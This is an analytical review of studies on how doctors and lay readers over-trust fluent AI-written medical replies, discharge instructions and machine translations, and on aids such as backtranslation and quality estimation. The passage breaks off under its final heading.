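In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

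PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without changing a word. These figures mean that for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. They were paying enough attention to change the text, so carelessness can't fully explain the missed errors. Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

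The misspelled medicine doesn't fit well with the idea that fluent prose hid the errors. A reader who judges text by its polish should notice a spelling mistake, yet most of the doctors left it in, though some may have seen it and thought it harmless. The main failure in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts was leaving out the urgency. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, explains that such errors are hard to catch because the reader has to recognise what is missing instead of correcting what is there.

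Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without an AI draft. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, and the researchers suspect that a run of good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. They also suggest that workload and a habit of deferring to automated tools may have contributed. Since every doctor saw the same well-written drafts, the simulation can't separate the effect of fluency from these other explanations.

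Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York that compared AI-written summaries with physician-written ones across 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in those than in the physicians'. The polished writing seems to have led the junior doctors to trust the AI's summaries too much, which is what the hospital worries about. But they may have edited less only because the wording needed less tidying.

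In everyday work, doctors turn down most AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a 19.4% usage rate among 75 health professionals at a New York City health system. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in hospital pilots, where clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Poor draft quality may be one reason. Researchers studied 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors for Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The AI replies often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

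So doctors do not generally trust AI drafts too readily. Biro's participants had to deal with every draft, whereas a doctor at work can ignore a bad one and start from scratch. The danger comes from the drafts that doctors choose to use, which are presumably the most plausible ones.

### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

A confident tone can mislead people independently of fluency, and it is easier to test because researchers can change it with a few words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 American online workers answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The text of these answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

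One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third group the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The rest of each answer stayed the same. A fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the web.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
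|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Gave the right answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Willing to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy and lowered agreement with the AI. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was also higher and agreement lower, but the differences from the group without hedges were not significant.

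Wrong AI answers lowered people's accuracy far more than right ones raised it. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people without AI found the right answer, compared with 33% of those who saw the unhedged AI answers. When it was right, accuracy rose from 78% without AI to 89% with it. If people behaved the same way with a better system, it would have to be right about 75% of the time before they did better with it than without it. The experiment doesn't show that AI search makes people worse informed overall, because the researchers deliberately selected Copilot's answers so that half were right.

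When the AI was wrong, hedging reduced people's errors but did not eliminate them. In the group shown first-person hedges, people got 52% of questions right when the AI's wrong answer was hedged, compared with 44% when it sounded sure. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both cases, raising accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

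The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was correct. That was acceptable in an experiment where half the answers were wrong. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted to hedges as they did in the experiment, random first-person hedges would lower people's accuracy by about two percentage points, and random impersonal hedges would lower it by about nine. Hedges are useful only if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

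Language models have not been good at expressing uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models tended to give decisive answers rather than hedged ones, and a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. A hedge can also make a wrong answer sound careful. One HealthTap patient in the Shekar study asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to.

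### Later tests of confidence, explanations and sources

The exact phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an AI's answer 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These gaps are much wider than those Kim and colleagues found. Participants in Kim's study went on to read a full answer with links, which probably weakened the effect of the opening phrase.

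*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's stated confidence matters little once people learn whether its answer is correct. In the experiment, a chatbot answered questions on gardening, mathematics and medicine, and showed its confidence in various ways. Whether it displayed high or low confidence accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in how much people's trust changed when they learned whether the answer was correct. Correctness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how positively people felt about the chatbot. Finding out about an error also had a large effect on people's opinion of the tool in the museum experiment with translated messages.

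*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A longer, smoother explanation could therefore do harm by making readers rely more on a wrong answer.

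Sources protect users only when users read them. In the 2024 experiment, participants said they had based their answer on the linked pages about twice as often as they had clicked a link, and one admitted to relying on the links' titles. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

### Discharge instructions written by AI in English

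Hospitals can also use AI to write discharge instructions before anyone translates them. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI* (2024), Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn 100 discharge summaries, which doctors write mainly for other doctors, into instructions for patients. Doctors and pharmacists compared each set of instructions with its summary. They found a potentially harmful problem that the AI had introduced in 18 of the 100 sets. Only half the sets included every follow-up step, and 42 added a step that was not in the summary.

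One summary listed a prescription for one 400 mg tablet of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, twice a day. In the AI's version, the dose was two tablets twice a day. Nothing in the wording suggests an error. The patient might still catch it, but only if she thinks to check the pharmacy label.

The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Transforming Discharge Summaries Into Patient Friendly Language Format Using GPT 4* reports a similar number for GPT-4, but in a different unit, physician reviews. Two physicians reviewed each of 50 summaries, and 18 of the 100 reviews raised a safety concern, usually about missing information. Between 9 and 18 of the summaries (18% to 36%) therefore had a concern from at least one physician.

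Both models are old. Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) say in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* that newer models have reduced the risk because they have better factual grounding and closer links to patients' records. They still want a clinician to approve everything before the patient sees it.

Figures from related tasks in 2026 support some of that optimism. Radiologists and family doctors judged 10.5% of AI-simplified breast imaging reports potentially misleading, according to *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*. The hospital summaries in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* did better. Of 100 that doctors assessed for safety, 88 had no potential for harm and one could have caused moderate harm, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.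 Those summaries were for other doctors, who are better placed than patients to notice missing information.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports less reassuring results for 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In follow-up care for cancer patients, the models' answers violated a safety criterion in 4% to 14% of cases and were unfaithful to the evidence in 35% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest rates of safety violations but the highest rate of unfaithful answers, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors the reviewers counted. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 18% from GPT-3.5, because the tasks and the definitions of harm differ.

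AI-written instructions can also be easier to understand. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults read either a GPT-4 letter or a conventional one and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The median score was 4 for the GPT-4 letter and 2 for the conventional one. The same clarity would make a wrong dose easier to follow. A patient confused by her instructions may call the hospital, but she will probably follow a clear instruction to take two tablets.

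### Fluency and the other reasons people trust an answer

None of these experiments varied fluency by itself. The table shows what the researchers did change.

| Study | What differed between the texts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Author, accuracy and, in one experiment, the source label | Not controlled |
| Biro and colleagues | Whether a draft contained an error | Not varied |
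| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | The opening hedge | Held constant |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Explanations, sources and inconsistencies | Not varied separately |

To test directly whether fluency misleads people, researchers could write a polished and a clumsy version of both right and wrong answers, keeping length and tone the same, and see which ones people follow. If fluency misleads, people should be more likely to follow a wrong answer when it is polished.

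The closest study to such a test among patients compared jargon with plain language. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* had 61 patients read a radiologist's report and an AI-written summary of it without knowing which was which. They found the summary far easier to read. Among the 31 patients who read about a simple case, trust in the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). This counts against the idea that people automatically trust readable text more. However, a sample of 31 could easily be too small to show a modest effect, and patients may also trust jargon because it sounds like a doctor.

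Health professionals can also judge a reply's style separately from its accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals compared replies by GPT-3.5 and by doctors. They rated the AI's replies higher for readability and empathy, but not significantly higher for accuracy.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' answers to questions about medicines with a chatbot's. Evaluators rated the physicians' answers higher, although longer answers might seem more thorough and the chatbot's median answer was 186 words to the physicians' 77. The evaluators also recognised almost every chatbot answer as AI, whereas Shekar's participants could only guess. Length may have been one of the clues, since the answers in Shekar's study all averaged between 40 and 47 words, but the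 evaluators' medical knowledge probably helped too.

An AI adviser's warmth seems to persuade people only indirectly, if at all. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI adviser was and how closely it tailored its advice to the user. Only people's trust in the adviser's competence predicted whether they went along with its advice, so liking it was not enough. An empathetic reply may still help an AI seem competent.

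People can also reject a correct, well-written answer because it doesn't match their expectations of medical advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants expected a consultation to end in treatment. Some called a chatbot that recommended rest "too passive", since advice without a prescription seemed worthless to them.

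Signs of authority appeared to make people more selective about which AI answers they trusted. When Shekar and colleagues told participants that a doctor had written the answers, trust rose for the high-accuracy AI answers but not significantly for the low-accuracy ones. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. Overall, the workers followed 85% of correct answers and 59% of incorrect ones. They followed 91% of correct answers and only 9% of incorrect ones when the chatbot was presented as coming from the health department. The researchers think this chatbot's interface slowed the workers down. The estimate is very imprecise, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

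Time pressure is a plausible cause among busy doctors, but none of these experiments varied it. It doesn't explain Kim and colleagues' results on medical questions, where people with the unhedged AI spent longer on each question than people without AI (2.1 minutes against 1.6) and still did worse. Ninety-three percent of those without AI said they had based their answer on a web search, compared with 19% of those with it. The AI's answer seems to have replaced the search that would have exposed its errors, and a clumsily worded answer might have had the same effect.

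Patients' lack of medical expertise makes errors harder for them to notice, and it can cause problems even when the model can produce correct medical information. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites evidence that models that did well when researchers tested them alone did less well with real users. Doctors can miss errors too. Primary care doctors know that a child with ketoacidosis needs emergency care, but 15 of the 20 in Biro's study still let the stomach bug explanation through.

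## Physicians deciding whether to hand over a translation they cannot read

The doctors who let the stomach bug explanation through could at least read the draft. When a doctor who knows no Chinese has her instructions translated into it, she must decide whether to give the patient a page she can't read herself.

### How clinicians manage without a shared language

*Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) reports more fully on the 20 interviews that Deng and colleagues also drew on. Nineteen of the 20 clinicians used Google Translate when they partly knew the patient's language, mainly to check a medical word. Only a few seem to have used it to communicate in a language they didn't know.

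Physicians decided case by case, according to what could go wrong. The family doctor who had turned to Google Translate in desperation also used it to ask patients about pain or nausea. Clinicians called an interpreter for anything that needed the patient's consent, partly to protect themselves. A kidney specialist expected no support after a mistake: "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a review of the research, found that clinicians also used Google Translate in what they considered lower-stakes interactions, such as taking a patient's history. But a history includes drug allergies, and a mistranslated answer about those can be dangerous.

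Physicians' use of AI translation has probably grown since 2022. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite an American Medical Association survey, published in 2025, in which 57% of US physicians were using it or planned to start within a year. Most clinicians who use translation software still choose general apps such as Google Translate over tools built for medicine, according to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025).

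The clinicians had worked out ways to check the work of human interpreters in languages they did not speak. One obstetrician asked interpreters to repeat in English what they had just told the patient. Another became suspicious if a short sentence took two minutes to interpret, or if bad news drew no reaction. Many asked patients to explain the plan back to them, although some patients say yes to everything and then tell the nurse about their doubts. A family doctor who couldn't find a Marshallese interpreter mimed and drew pictures, then had the patient do the same.

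Most of these checks depend on a conversation, so they don't help much with a page that the patient will read at home. Clinicians wanted someone else, ideally a hospital board or a medical society, to have checked the software. One surgeon told Deng and colleagues that if a tool were certified for medical translation, "I don't think I would question that." Certification could show that a tool makes few errors overall, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether a particular patient's instructions contain one.

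### Translating the text back into English

Backtranslation is the machine equivalent of asking an interpreter to repeat the message in English. The doctor writes instructions in English and the software translates them into Chinese. The software then translates the Chinese back into English without using the original, and the doctor compares the two English versions.

Translating the Chinese back into English is an imperfect check, because the return translation also comes from a machine and can contain errors of its own. If it were always faithful, a wrong dose in a well-written Chinese sentence would come back as a wrong dose in English. The patient might never notice such an error, but the doctor would, because she knows what she wrote.

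Checking a translation by translating it back into English can lead a reader to trust a bad translation or reject a good one. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives the example of "tit for tat", which an online translator turned into a meaningless Portuguese phrase and then back into "tit for tat". Conversely, an English sentence inviting readers to follow a link to a home page became acceptable Italian, but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page."

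Somers also ran four texts through five free translation systems and scored the outward and round-trip translations by how closely their wording matched a reference text. The two sets of scores were unrelated on one standard measure (a correlation of −0.04) but had a correlation of 0.61 on another. Somers acknowledged that a translation can score well on both measures by matching words even if it makes no sense. The systems of 2005 often translated word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, which made it easy for the original words to reappear after the round trip.

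Neural systems can also hide errors when they translate the Chinese back into English. They favour likely English as well as English that matches the source, so they may turn a slightly garbled Chinese instruction into the clear sentence that doctors usually write. The doctor may then take the good English as evidence that the Chinese, which she cannot read, is also good.

A recent experiment with farm machinery manuals shows how strong this effect can be. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in manuals translated into 24 languages. Some errors changed a number or a unit, while others removed a "not" or weakened "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the text back into English, before and after extra training on the same manufacturer's manuals. The training raised the model's translation scores, but its back-translations then hid many planted errors that had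 been visible before. Weakened obligations were hidden most often.

The trained model had probably learned the usual wording of the English manuals and reproduced it. Hospital templates are repetitive too, so a system trained on a hospital's old instructions might restore their standard wording in the same way. Oksanen used an automatic judge instead of human readers and a model much smaller than the commercial ones, so the study can't show how often doctors would miss an error for this reason.

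Using a different model to translate the text back into English could help, since one model might make the same mistake in both directions. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested this with models from late 2025. On average, the match with the original English was almost the same whether the same model or a different one translated the text back (a difference of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the score for Claude Opus 4.5's translations fell from 0.987 to 0.976 when other models translated them back. This suggests that using one model for both directions does little to inflate the average score, but the scoring software can overlook a missing "not", so the result provides little evidence about dangerous errors.

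### Estimating quality with software

The other aid, quality estimation, gives the doctor a judgment of the translation instead of a text. Software uses the English and the Chinese to predict how a human would rate the translation, without needing a correct translation for comparison.

Some versions rely on the probability that the translation system assigned to each word it produced. A wrong word that fits the sentence can have a high probability, so this method is likely to miss fluent errors. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) used it in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* to highlight suspect words in red. The method was poor at finding wrong words, and they noted that it wasn't designed to catch wrong numbers or names.

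Other versions use a separate neural network trained on human ratings of translations. This network compares the two texts directly, but it learns to predict general quality rather than harm to a patient. Dropping "not" changes only one word in an otherwise fine sentence. Oksanen cites a 2021 test in which a strong model of this kind missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. In a competition that year to detect critical errors in English-to-German translations, the best system's correlation with the correct labels was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

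### An experiment with 65 physicians

Each method has a known weakness, so the practical question is which one leads doctors to better decisions. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested both methods on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Seventeen percent said they used Google Translate for discharge instructions about once a month, and another 14% said they used it more often.

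The team used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six sets of San Francisco emergency instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning and agreed on a rating for its clinical risk. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They rated nine as a moderate risk or worse.

The 65 physicians first saw each of 28 English sentences with only its Chinese translation. They decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. They then went through the same sentences again with help. Thirty-five saw a backtranslation by Google Translate, and 30 saw a label from COMET-QE, a quality estimation system.

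COMET-QE produces a score from −1 to 1, which few doctors could interpret, so the team divided the scale into three bands and described each in words. They set the boundaries using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. The table compares the labels with the bilingual physicians' ratings.

| Label (shortened) | COMET-QE score | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
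|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning is consistent with the source | 0.101 or more | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 0.072 to 0.101 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Preserves only some of the meaning | Below 0.072 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Of the nine risky translations, two received the best label, five received the middle label, which sounds mildly reassuring, and only two received the clear warning. The middle band is very narrow, so a small change in the score could move a translation from the best label to the worst.

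### Scoring decisions and confidence together

A wrong decision is more dangerous when the doctor is certain, because an unsure doctor may ask someone. Mehandru and colleagues therefore used confidence-weighted accuracy. A correct decision scores the physician's confidence rating divided by 5, and a wrong decision scores the negative of that. The final score is the average over all 28 sentences and can range from −1 to 1.

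Suppose a doctor makes 20 correct decisions with a confidence of 4 and 8 wrong ones with a confidence of 5. The correct decisions earn 20 × 0.8 = 16 points and the wrong ones lose 8 × 1 = 8. The score is (16 − 8) / 28, or about 0.29, although the doctor was right 71% of the time. If her confidence had been 5 when she was right and 4 when she was wrong, the same decisions would have scored 0.49.

The measure has two drawbacks. It penalizes withholding a harmless translation as much as handing over a life-threatening one. It also lets anyone who is right more than half the time raise their score by being more confident, without changing any decisions. For example, a doctor with 18 correct decisions scores 0.17 if their confidence is always 3 and 0.23 if it is always 4.

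### Better overall scores, but more missed dangers

The paper's results appear to be these scores multiplied by 100. The physicians' average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation (p = 0.03). It rose from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Both groups did poorly without help. A doctor who handed over every translation with full confidence would have scored 7, because 15 of the 28 were adequate. The physicians' own judgment therefore added little. A doctor who handed over only the translations labelled "consistent", with a confidence of 3 each time, would have scored 21, close to the quality estimation group's 19.6. Both groups saw every sentence twice, and only one improved, so practice probably doesn't explain the gain. Greater confidence may explain part of it.

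The results look very different for individual sentences. The next table gives the share of physicians who decided correctly on each of the seven sentences that Mehandru and colleagues published as a sample.

| Sentence (shortened) | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
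| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Norco for pain, but no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Two of the 35 physicians who saw a backtranslation would have given the patient the faulty Chinese translation of the antibiotic instruction, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw a label. The label was part of the problem, because COMET-QE put the only two high-risk translations of the 28, the antibiotics and the knee, in the "retains most of the meaning" band. That may have been a fair description of the antibiotic translation as a whole, but a patient needs the complete dosage information. Even with the clear warning, a fifth of those who saw labels would have handed over the life-threatening translation.

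Backtranslation failed on the sentence telling the patient to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, and the labels did no better. Only 11 of the 35 physicians who saw the English backtranslation decided correctly. If the error in the Chinese disappeared in the backtranslation, as it did with "tit for tat", they had no way to find it.

### Why catching more errors did not raise the score

Backtranslation helped physicians reject bad translations but also led them to reject good ones. Physicians given backtranslations scored higher on the inadequate translations than those given labels, but lower on the adequate ones.

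A rough calculation suggests that physicians withheld about nine of the 15 good translations. If they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, a score of 8.6 means about 16 correct decisions out of 28. They plausibly withheld ten of the 13 inadequate translations, since they averaged 87% on the six riskier sentences in the table. That would leave only about six correct decisions to hand over a good translation.

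Clumsy English in the back-translations may have discouraged physicians from handing over the Chinese versions. One instruction explained that the patient had been in hospital after passing out when staff placed an IV line. In the backtranslation, the reason for the hospital stay became "because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The Chinese verb is marked as completed, so the error in "lose" arose in the translation back into English, but a physician could easily attribute it to the Chinese text.

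So the physicians did not simply find backtranslations reassuring, although the earlier study by Zouhar and colleagues might suggest they would. In that study, 52 English speakers used machine translation to write requests in Czech or Estonian for online forms, and could reword their English if they were unhappy with the result. Seeing a backtranslation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points out of 5 but did not significantly improve the translations they submitted. Most of those translations were already good, averaging 4.2 out of 5 for quality, so much of the extra confidence was probably justified. By contrast, nearly half the translations shown to the physicians were inadequate, and the backtranslations often gave them good reason to worry.

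For medication instructions, the physicians' results favour backtranslation despite its lower overall score. Sending a patient home with the wrong antibiotic instructions is worse than withholding a correct sentence, but the score weights both errors equally. The choice is less clear for an appointment reminder. Mehandru and colleagues argue in their earlier paper that no translation is often better than a wrong one in high-stakes settings. But at least four of the 13 inadequate translations in the experiment carried a mild or insignificant risk, and a patient may be better off with one of those than with a sentence in English.

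Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. Doctors could read backtranslations only for sentences with a poor label, which would save time but leave the two risky translations labelled "consistent" unchecked. They could instead withhold a sentence whenever either aid looked bad, which would catch more errors but discard even more good translations.

The physicians seemed more comfortable with the labels. Those who had seen labels rated their confidence in using COMET-QE in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, while those who had seen backtranslations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6. The two groups rated different systems, so the scores don't directly compare the aids. Asked what they wanted from such a tool, the physicians chose a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter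 in medicine. A doctor could read a plain yes or no faster than a backtranslation, but would have nothing else to check if a "yes" was wrong.

### What would change in a hospital today

The experiment tested the translation systems available at the time on only 28 sentences in one language pair, and the team chose complicated sentences and words with several meanings. The experiment's error rate of 46% is far above the 19% that the San Francisco group found for Chinese in 2019, so the results are better evidence of how doctors handle difficult sentences than of how they would handle an ordinary page.

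The physicians also had to imagine that an interpreter had already gone over each sentence with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. Both instructions probably made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation, because clinicians in the 2022 interviews worried about blame, and a patient without an interpreter has only the written translation to rely on. In practice, doctors might withhold more translations. They would also have options that the experiment didn't include, such as rewriting the English and translating it again.

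No later experiment appears to have given clinicians these aids with translations from newer models. In the closest one, *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), English speakers who were not clinicians decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour.

Better translations would make warnings less informative, even if the estimation software worked as well as before. In the 2023 experiment, 9 of the 14 translations that missed the "consistent" label were inadequate, so a doctor had good reason to take a warning seriously. GPT-4 later mistranslated about 5.4% of Chinese sentences from emergency instructions in San Francisco. If the software checked 1,000 such translations and performed at its 2023 rates, it would withhold the "consistent" label from about 37 of the 54 wrong ones and 315 of the 946 right ones. Only about one warning in ten would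 be justified, and busy doctors might start to ignore them. The other 17 wrong translations would reach the doctor labelled "consistent".

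## Four ways to help people check a translation they cannot read

In the physicians' experiment, doctors caught more of the dangerous Chinese sentences with backtranslation than with quality labels, but backtranslation also led them to withhold many good ones. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Dayeon Ki, Kevin Duh and Marine Carpuat compared backtranslation with three other aids. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanting to share it with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and marked each translation either "Safe to share as-is" or "Needs bilingual review before sharing".

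Everyone judged each translation twice, first unaided and then with one randomly assigned aid. The researchers excluded one person who failed both attention checks, leaving 18 people and 360 decisions for each aid.

### What participants saw

- Highlighted errors. Quality estimation software called xCOMET coloured suspect words in the Spanish as minor, major or critical errors. If it found none, the screen read "AI did not detect any errors".
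- A written explanation. The language model Llama 3 assessed the Spanish in a few sentences of English, 46 words on average. The researchers did not ask it whether the translation was safe to share.
- Backtranslation. Google Translate put the Spanish back into English.
- A question-and-answer table. Each row had a question about the English sentence, an answer drawn from the original and an answer drawn from the backtranslation. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

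Highlights on a Spanish text are of limited use to someone who can't read Spanish. One participant complained that the tool "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". The written explanation avoids that problem, but readers have to trust the model's assessment. Backtranslation and the table give them two pieces of English text to compare for themselves.

### How AskQE builds the table

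The table comes from a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat describe in *AskQE* (2025). It resembles what doctors do when they ask a patient to explain the plan back to them, except that software answers the questions. One of the test phrases was "or if you have high blood pressure". The researchers had GPT-4o plant an error in the Spanish, which then meant "very high blood pressure". The method works as follows:

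1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the English. Here there is only one, that the person has high blood pressure.
2. A smaller model checks each fact against the English sentence and discards any that contradict it.
3. Llama 3 writes questions that the English can answer. For this phrase it wrote one, in poor English: "What might does he have?"
4. Llama 3 answers the question from the English: "high blood pressure".
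5. Google translates the Spanish back into English, and Llama 3 answers the same question from that version: "very high blood pressure".

A reader who sees the two answers side by side can decide whether "very" matters. It could matter, because a patient with ordinary high blood pressure might think the warning doesn't apply to them.

AskQE can also turn the answers into a score, but the score is less useful here. One version measures how many words the two answers share. All three words of the first answer appear in the second, and three of the second answer's four words appear in the first, so the score is 2 × (1 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.86 out of 1. That looks like a good match.

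The score is best at detecting translations that contradict the original. Ki and colleagues found an average of 0.475 for planted errors that reversed a meaning and 0.746 for omissions. Additions that changed the meaning averaged 0.809, almost the same as harmless changes such as synonyms and misspellings (0.812 to 0.840). This is probably because the questions come from the English, so none of them is directly about something that appears only in the Spanish. That is a serious gap when checking translations by language models, which sometimes add plausible details.

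The table also inherits the main weakness of backtranslation, which is that it can hide errors. When Ki and colleagues had GPT-4 check, about 13% of the planted Spanish omissions and reversals were no longer visible in the backtranslation. They had expected a good translation system to hide few errors, and at worst to add new ones that would make users too cautious. When an error is hidden, the two answers can match, and the table then shows orange, which reassures the reader.

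### Which aids improved decisions

| | Highlights | Explanation | Backtranslation | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the aid | 0.593 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.659 |
| Accuracy with the aid | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 52 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 36 (10.0%) | 48 (13.3%) | 26 (7.2%) | 28 (7.8%) |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.83 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

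The people who used the table made the most accurate decisions, but they had also been the most accurate before they saw it. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, while the backtranslation group's rose by 11.3. Explanations and highlights produced gains about half as large (5.9 and 5.4 points), and the gain from highlights was not statistically significant. So comparing two English versions seems to help more than receiving a verdict. There is no good evidence that the table works better than plain backtranslation, which contains the same information in a less organised form.

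Even the table's lead over the written explanation is uncertain. The paper reports it as significant, but the test appears to treat all 360 decisions in a group as independent, when they came from only 18 people. The paper also gives wider confidence intervals that seem to account for each person making many decisions. A rough calculation from these gives p = 0.15 for the table against the explanation, and p = 0.04 for the table against highlights.

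### The explanation that people liked

Participants rated the written explanation exactly as helpful as backtranslation and the table. One of them wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish". Participants who used the explanation corrected as many wrong decisions as those who used the other two methods, but they also changed far more right decisions to wrong ones. The explanation produced a net gain of 21 correct decisions, compared with 42 for backtranslation and 40 for the table.

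*Should I Share this Translation?* uses "over-reliance" for any switch from a right decision to a wrong one, including a decision to reject a good translation. Of the 48 such switches after explanations, 31 rejected good translations and 17 approved bad ones. These counts suggest that fluent explanations persuading people to trust bad translations was not the main problem. Switches to approving a bad translation, the dangerous kind, were about as common with highlights (16) and backtranslation (16), and somewhat rarer with the table (12).

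The explanations therefore made people too suspicious more often than too trusting. When people were too suspicious in this study, a bilingual reviewer checked the translation, which is much better than a wrong dose. Too much suspicion would do more harm in a hospital with no reviewer on duty, because the patient might go home with nothing in Spanish.

Nobody checked whether the explanations were correct, so it is unclear whether participants followed wrong explanations or misread correct ones. One participant valued the explanation for separating "a direct translation versus a natural translation". If Llama 3 often commented on style, some participants may have rejected clumsily worded translations that had the right meaning, confusing fluency with adequacy.

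A language model can also make the opposite mistake and miss real errors in a translation. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fluency may mislead models judging translations, causing them to overlook the actual quality. An explanation from such a model would reassure the sender about the errors that the recipient is least likely to notice.

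### Confirming good translations and catching bad ones

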